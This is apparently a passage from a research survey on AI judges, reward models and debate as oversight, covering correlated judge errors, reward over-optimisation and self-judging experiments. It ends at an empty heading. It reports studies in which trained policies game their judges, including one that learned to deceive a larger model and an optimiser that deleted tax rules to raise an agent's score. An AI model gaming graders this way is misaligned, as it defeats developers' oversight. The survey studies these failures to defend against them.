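Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers, so each has a false-positive rate of 20%. A developer rewards an answer only if both accept it. If p is the false-positive rate and ρ the correlation between the judges' acceptances of wrong answers, then

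share of wrong answers that both accept = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With independent judges, ρ is zero and the share is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. With a correlation of 0.35, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.16, or 9.6%. The second judge then catches about half of the wrong answers that the first misses, while a developer who assumed independence would expect four-fifths.

The correlation between pairs of judges isn't enough to determine how often a larger panel will accept wrong answers. For example, two different patterns both give a correlation of 0.35, with each judge accepting 20% of wrong answers. In the first, a quarter of the wrong answers are persuasive, and each judge independently accepts 61% of those and about 6% of the rest. In the second, 8% of the wrong answers fool every judge, and each judge independently accepts 13% of the others.

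| Pattern | Both of two accept | All of five accept | At least three of five accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 0.03% | 6% |
| Some answers are persuasive | 9.6% | 2.1% | 18% |
| Some answers fool every judge | 9.6% | 8.0% | 10% |

If some wrong answers are persuasive but don't fool every judge, a majority vote is hardly better than one judge. Requiring all five judges to agree helps a lot, though it also rejects more right answers. Adding judges soon stops helping under either rule if some answers fool every judge. A developer needs some answers of known quality to tell which case applies. These figures also assume that nobody has trained the policy to satisfy the panel, since such training would push the policy towards answers that every judge accepts.

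Real panels look closer to the correlated rows than to the independent one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. To express what a panel is worth, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

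where k is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. However many judges a developer adds at that correlation, the total can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single judge, and weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. Each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated, so choosing judges from different companies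 did not reliably make their errors independent.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By Kohli's formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. The correlation estimate rests on only a few dozen errors per model, and its 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 0.68, but even the lower end is far from independence.

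### Are people's errors more independent?

People's errors correlate too, and AI judges have probably learned some of them from human labels. But people also err because they are tired, careless, unfamiliar with the subject or following a different idea of what is good. Many of these errors vary from person to person, and there is no obvious reason for an AI judge to repeat them.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people, partly because Kohli drew the ten labels for each item at random from the pool of 100, which hides any habits particular annotators carried from item to item. The answer key was also the majority view of the same pool, so a mistake that most people made counted as the right answer, and any model that avoided it was marked wrong.

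A similar doubt affects any study that uses human labels as the answer key. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with human labels. The judges may share a blind spot, or the human raters may have followed a convention that was missing from the rubric. Comparing responses to creative tasks avoids this problem because it needs no answer key. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' responses to such tasks resembled each other much more than different people's did. This is only indirect evidence about how models judge, because the study looked at what they write.

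A person can be a useful check even when less accurate than the judge. Suppose, using invented figures for the person, that a human reviewer accepts 30% of wrong answers, the judge accepts 20%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.07. Both would then accept about 7.3% of wrong answers, compared with 9.6% for two AI judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.35. None of these studies measured the correlation between a person's errors and an AI judge's, which a developer would need to know when deciding where to spend human effort.

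Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, so a less capable model can also supply some of the missing independence, though the benefit depends on how the developer uses it. When the researchers gave five small models equal votes alongside six leading ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% for the six alone. But a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

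## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its own verdicts?

A judge's flaws matter more during training than a one-off test suggests, because the policy learns to write more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers of one persuasive kind and 5% of all others. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers are persuasive, a developer who tests the judge will measure a false-positive rate of about 6%. If training raises the persuasive share to half, the rate rises to 47.5%.

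*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial contract review system in which an optimiser repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise its score. In one case, a software bug had labelled a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the omission, the judge counted that as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In another case, the judge's score for the agent's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

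A policy can learn to exploit a flaw in the judge only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers the flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a small Qwen model would exploit first when trained on mathematics problems by multiplying how often the policy wrote each type of bad answer by how often the judge accepted that type. The policy wrote 256 answers per training step. If 4% are of some type and the judge accepts 60% of those, the policy receives about six undeserved rewards per step. If another type makes up only 1% of answers but the judge accepts 90% of them, the policy receives about two. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the type with the highest product, while the type that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

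The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the 93.3% accurate model it was built from in only one. No exploitation occurred on easy problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Most of those fail on a hard problem, so a bad answer that the judge accepted carried about 2.6 times as much weight there as on an easy problem. Lyu and colleagues had planted the bad answers in the policy's earlier training, and without them they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often policies find such flaws unaided.

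### Over-optimising a reward model

Researchers had measured the same problem in reward models before AI judges became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true score to compare with the reward model's score, but human labels were too expensive. They used a large reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. When they optimised a policy against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

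Simple curves fitted the true score well. Let d be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so that it measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. One way to optimise is to draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which gives

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning gives

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects the early benefit and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4.

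The fall in the true score suggests that the reward model's errors were concentrated in certain kinds of answer, which the policy then learned to write. Random errors alone would not normally produce such a fall. If the reward model's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true score, about half of any gain in the model's score would be real, and the true score would keep rising.

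Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had only the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) likewise treats the safe amount of optimisation as dependent on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the true score.

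In both of these experiments, another model supplied the true score, so the researchers couldn't detect errors that model shared with the training signal. Using problems with known answers avoids this limitation.

### School arithmetic with a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. The main policy had 4 billion parameters. Zhou deliberately lowered its accuracy to about 21% by switching off its reasoning and making it answer in a fixed format, so that there would be many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

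In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them without an answer key. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Zhou also checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against known solutions, which were not used in judging or training. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

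The judge changes during self-judging, so it might have become more lenient. To check this, Zhou had a copy of the original judge assess the answers on a subset of 128 test questions. This copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. *What Is Missing* (2026) hypothesizes that a fixed judge makes training more stable than one that changes with the policy. That may be true, but in Zhou's test, the fixed copy accepted almost as many of the wrong answers as the changing judge.

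Zhou also ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the judge's pass rate was not inflated, so the judge's verdicts, not DPO itself, had caused the problem.

### How large can the gap get?

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge passes the right answers it doesn't reject and the wrong answers it wrongly accepts:

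pass rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between what the judge reports and the truth:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

The gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers, because f is at most 1 and m is at least 0.

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was about 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. The judge was therefore already badly wrong. Training raised the average gap to 0.735, about four-fifths of the way from 0.51 to the limit of 0.791.

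| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, arithmetic, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8B, arithmetic, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B, harder arithmetic, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B, factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

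The gap was small where accuracy was high, mainly because there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the model could reason, the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers. If a policy is right 99% of the time, the gap can't exceed one percentage point even if the judge accepts every mistake. A small gap is therefore reassuring about average performance, but it offers little reassurance when the rare mistakes are serious.

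### Larger judges and panels

An obvious remedy is to use a better or different judge. Zhou had other models judge the 4B policy's answers from one run, without training them or the policy further. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three did.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
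| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Unanimous panel of three | 44% | 55% |

Across the three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers on average after training. Correlated errors, which weaken panels even without training, explain only part of this failure. The larger problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers by itself. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, the product of the three judges' acceptance rates.

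When the panel's verdict was used as the reward, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't change. Qwen3-14B, which had taken no part in the training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%, so the policy had evidently learned something that persuades judges in general. Training against Llama alone left a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 for self-judging on the same questions, but Llama had been the stricter judge from the start.

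Zhou also argues that no ordinary voting rule can solve the problem, assuming that all the judges respond to the same measure of how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible, each judge accepts more of them, and so does any rule under which an extra favourable vote never counts against an answer. The assumption is probably too strong, since Llama's rate rose much less than the others', but the measured results don't depend on it.

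### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to work out the answer itself and reject the policy's answer if unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. The share of wrong answers accepted fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. These figures come from the subset of 128 questions, of which the policy got about 90 wrong, so 1.2% is roughly one answer. On the full test, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers was about as good at rejecting wrong answers, and it accepted 97% of the right ones.

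If the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy on those questions

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate should have been at most 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, which shows that the judge didn't work independently even though it was told to.

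Zhou also trained the policy using rewards from the judge that solved the problems without first seeing the policy's answers. In three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The remedy therefore prevented false progress, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

The remedy depended on a judge that was much better at the task than the policy. The same model solved 21% of the problems as the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, and 93% as the judge. If the judge had also solved only 21%, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 79%, which would offer little protection. On problems at the limit of what the best models can do, a developer may have no judge that is so much better than the policy.

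In an experiment that involved no training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge chose among them. When the model judged its own programs, the gap grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for its choice among 16, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the judge commit to its own solution first raised the gap to 0.64, because most of those solutions were wrong. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing to a solution first lowered the gap from 0.38 to 0.23.

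Zhou repeated the full arithmetic experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. The judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and stayed about level in the other two, so this kind of reward hacking is not inevitable. A Qwen judge that solved each problem before grading it kept the false-positive rate near 0.5% in all three runs that used it. But this judge could use up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), compared with 256 for the ordinary judge, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

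These models are all small, few developers would suppress a model's reasoning in practice, and the main task has answers that a program can match exactly. The size of the 0.74 gap is therefore weak evidence about what happens in a leading developer's training. The finding that a policy can learn to convince judges it did not encounter in training seems more likely to apply there.

### What could a judge commit to on questions of value?

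Whether a chatbot should write a homeschool curriculum that leaves out evolution is a question with no single numerical answer for the judge to check replies against. The judge could write its own ideal reply first, but an equally good reply might have almost no sentences in common with it. Instead, the judge could commit to criteria before reading the answers, such as that a good reply warns the parent that college biology builds on evolution. Zhou mentions committing to a rubric as future work. Fixing the criteria in advance would make it harder for the judge to adopt a standard that happens to fit a persuasive answer, and people could read the criteria and object to them.

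But the mathematical guarantee would disappear, because the ceiling on false positives came from the judge's accuracy, and nobody can calculate how often a judge's criteria for a contested question are right. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3, which gave different verdicts on that curriculum, might well commit to different criteria, and each could then apply its own perfectly.

Experiments in medicine and science show that fixed criteria can miss faults in a model's answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model against rubrics written before it answered. They then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its medical answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained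 model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or getting facts right.

That result came from the run with a strong training judge. A weak one, GPT-4o-mini, added errors of its own. As medical training went on, the three other judges unanimously rejected a growing share of its newly awarded credits, from 39% to 65%. Under the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore reduces one kind of failure but can't supply criteria that the rubric leaves out. Rubrics may work better when their writers have a good reference answer to start from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on a health benchmark, compared with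 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score is a weaker commitment. Wahi spent four rounds rewording the instructions of a judge that rated software, without improving its agreement with the reference scores. Putting the reasons first then raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, but most of the reference scores came from a strong model. A judge that has already read the answer can also still fit its reasons to that answer.

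Consistency is another tempting substitute for a known answer. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma model on its own verdicts about moral arguments (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026). They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments at a time, compared every pair in both orders and learned from the results.

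After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's choice in 6.6% of ambiguous moral scenarios, down from 14.3%. A developer who took consistent choices as a sign of good moral judgement would have recorded an improvement. The model's advice also became much more direct. But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%) and accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the order in which it saw other people's arguments affected its judgement of them more than before.

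De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't test a fixed judge, so self-judging may not have caused the results. Some people would also dispute the official moral of a fable. Even so, none of the measures of sound judgement clearly improved.

### Open-ended tasks and penalties written during training

Training on everyday writing and conversation can go wrong in the same way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against small judges that had learned from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges didn't reason before scoring, the scores they gave approached the maximum, but the scores gpt-oss-120b gave eventually fell. Bigger judges only delayed the fall, and rubrics didn't prevent it.

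When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the scores from the larger model kept rising too. The researchers discovered only by reading the answers that one policy had learned to deceive the larger model without doing what users asked. GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, was also misled, preferring this policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

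A human reference answer doesn't necessarily help if the judge uses it loosely. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small Qwen model to predict the next line of a conversation. The judge, a copy of the model from before this training, scored each attempt by how well it captured the meaning and content of the real line. The scores rose throughout training, but when two people compared the trained model's lines with the real ones, they never preferred the model's. They preferred the original model's lines 36.5% of the time, and those of a model trained directly on the human lines 47.25% of the time.

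One newer remedy tries to catch such faults while training is still under way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for counselling and creative writing. Reward models fitted to people's preferences supplied the main score. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 recent answers with their scores, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and could write a penalty for one of them. A judge then checked every new answer against the current list:

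reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

The method drops a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The table shows scores on external benchmarks.

| Task | Training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
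| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the benchmark score's peak and made the later decline smaller, but didn't eliminate it. Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model for counselling by retraining it with about 15,000 extra pairs that illustrated the bad habits. The policy then exploited mostly different habits, and the score again rose and fell. This is a good reason to keep looking for faults throughout training instead of correcting the reward model once.

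Other researchers are working on detection. *Checking the Checkers* cites an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked training runs in one study. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers give a judge known biases, so they can test whether a detector finds the resulting faults. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They measure how much less probability the policy assigns to its own rubric-guided answers when it isn't given the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the outside judges' scores peaked, so it could indicate when to stop training.

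Baldo and colleagues' method can respond only to faults that appear in the sampled answers and that the penalty-writing model recognises as faults. Five training steps produce 2,560 answers, and the model reads 32 of them. A fault that occurs in one answer in a thousand has about a 3% chance of appearing in such a sample, and the method adds a penalty only if it has examples from at least two prompts.

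## Can debate and critique help a weaker judge catch a stronger model's errors?

The penalty-writing model in Baldo and colleagues' experiment read only a small sample of the answers. A more thorough approach is to have a second model criticise every answer and to reward that model when its criticism convinces the judge. The judge then only has to check whether the alleged fault is real, which is often much easier than finding it. For example, a reviewer may need an hour to find a bug in a long program but only a minute to run the one input that a critic says will crash it.

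In experiments on code, logic and mathematics, debate and critique have helped some weak judges label stronger models' answers more accurately, but have made no difference to others. Almost all the evidence comes from questions with a right answer.

### Why honesty is supposed to win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models through a zero-sum debate. Each model answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. After training, a developer can use the models' answers without holding a debate.

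In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no reply that could change the judge's mind. By then the judge has only one narrow point to settle, such as how long an expedited passport takes. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Alaska wasn't the best choice, and Bob should have won.

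The debate proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", because the opponent needs to find only one objection that the liar can't answer. If the claim is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues regard the claim as something to test in each setting.

They use prime numbers to show how little the judge may have to do. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are actually 78,498. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to divide that half in turn. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one test,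 instead of checking up to a million numbers.

Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. A judge with limited computing time can handle problems in the class NP by only checking proposed answers. The same judge can handle the larger class PSPACE by watching a perfectly played debate. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

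They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could only show the judge real pixels, whereas a language model can invent its evidence.

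Even in this proposal, Irving and colleagues suggested saving people's time by training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, since judging should be easier than debating.

### Arguments too long to check

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob knows which half of the range is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found that debaters often lack this kind of knowledge. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer, and neither debater could locate the fatal error in the argument. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

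They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. An honest debater can run a test that proves the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look so different, but they could not find a reliable difference in the physics debates.

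Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks one step at random has only a 1% chance of finding the error, so telling this argument apart from a fully correct one takes many checks. In one of the physics examples, the debaters' largest disagreement about any single claim was whether it was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't help, because honest ones can be just as long. An expert may know an answer from experience and still need dozens of steps to justify it to a layperson.

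Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is. Alice then picks one and asserts that Bob's probability is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down further, Bob estimates again, and so on until a person judges the last claim directly. In simplified form, one round pays

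Alice's reward = direction × (truth − Bob's probability)

Here direction is +1 if she called the probability too low and −1 if she called it too high, and truth is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. Bob's reward is the negative of hers.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can be certain that the argument as a whole fails and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says his probability for one of them is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says it is too high, so she gains nothing by hiding the error.

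Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can find suitable probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so that number has to stay small. Their method also rejects some sound arguments, because Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, for some small number ρ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

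In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs every one of 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a single randomly placed error gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but always ruins the conclusion. Long mathematical proofs are like this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them by computer. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the judge won't credit it. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it means the method can't reward some correct answers.

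The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error. The paper includes no experiments with language models. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions and assumes that the person's final judgement is correct.

### Critics as assistants to human labellers

Researchers used AI critics to help people before pairing such critics with AI judges. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to point out faults in summaries. One faulty summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. Labellers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more faults. They were also 50% more likely to find the faults that people had planted in misleading summaries.

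Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that a model's ability to describe a fault was catching up with its ability to tell that a summary had one. A critic may therefore fail to mention a fault it can detect.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. To establish what a good critique should contain, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The critic's training relied on these planted bugs because a labeller who knew the bug could see whether a critique had caught it.

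CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the errors were ChatGPT's own, labellers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of those tasks didn't involve code.

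The critic also invented bugs, and its longer critiques included more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who started from the critic's draft often deleted some of its comments. These teams found about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. An AI judge that reads a critique has to do this filtering itself, and more recent research has largely been about whether it can.

### One adviser or two

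To test whether the disagreement itself helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But assigning answers makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because the model must defend answers it might never have given.

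The benefit of debate also depended on what the judge could see. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, the debaters could read and quote from a story that the judge couldn't see, and debate clearly helped. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton, included mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. On those problems, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat a judge that answered alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from helping it to reason.

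An AI judge that labels ordinary chat answers usually sees everything, so the smaller gains are probably the better guide. Khan's set-up may more closely resemble the case of an agent that has worked for hours and left a record too long for the judge to read carefully.

### Debate as a source of labels

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. The proposer solves a problem and argues for its solution. The critic, which is the same model in another role, decides whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues without a critic. Neither condition forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

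The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 visual logic puzzles. Tests or an exact solution, which the judge didn't see, determined which answers were right. The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, the average of its score for identifying right answers and its score for identifying wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

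The table shows how much debate raised the score over consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking before it reached a correct verdict. The ranges cover versions with and without further rounds of argument.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
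| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The 14.0-point gain from debate for the larger Qwen pair partly reflects the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better under consultancy and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. They didn't repeat the logic experiments with the simpler wording.

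In the three successful pairings, debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of right answers it rejected hardly changed. For training, reducing false positives is more useful than reducing false negatives. But a judge that had accepted 40% of wrong answers would still accept at least 30%, and a model could learn to exploit those errors during training.

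Rebuttals didn't help. Verdicts based only on the opening statements matched those reached after the full debate 94% to 99% of the time, and the scores were statistically indistinguishable. A second consultant wasn't an adequate substitute for the critic, at least on the code problems. A developer could therefore save money on labelling by collecting one answer and one critique before asking for the verdict.

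### When does a critic help?

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the answer. This was true in the three successful pairings. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. It wasn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in all five pairings.

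The judge must also check the critic's claims, but having a critic can make a judge less careful. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own checking in at least two-thirds of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in less than a third and mostly summarised what the debaters had written.

These conditions are plausible, but both failed to hold in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether meeting just one would be enough. Elasky and colleagues call them a well-supported hypothesis rather than an established law. A developer can measure both on problems with known answers before relying on debate for labels.

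In the successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own. The best reason for a developer to still use the judge's verdict instead of the critic's is probably trust. The critic is a copy of the stronger model that the developer is trying to supervise, and its verdicts may stop being honest once training rewards it for winning. A judge that checks specific allegations offers some protection against this, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train any model on the labels, so they couldn't test how much.

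### Training the critic to win

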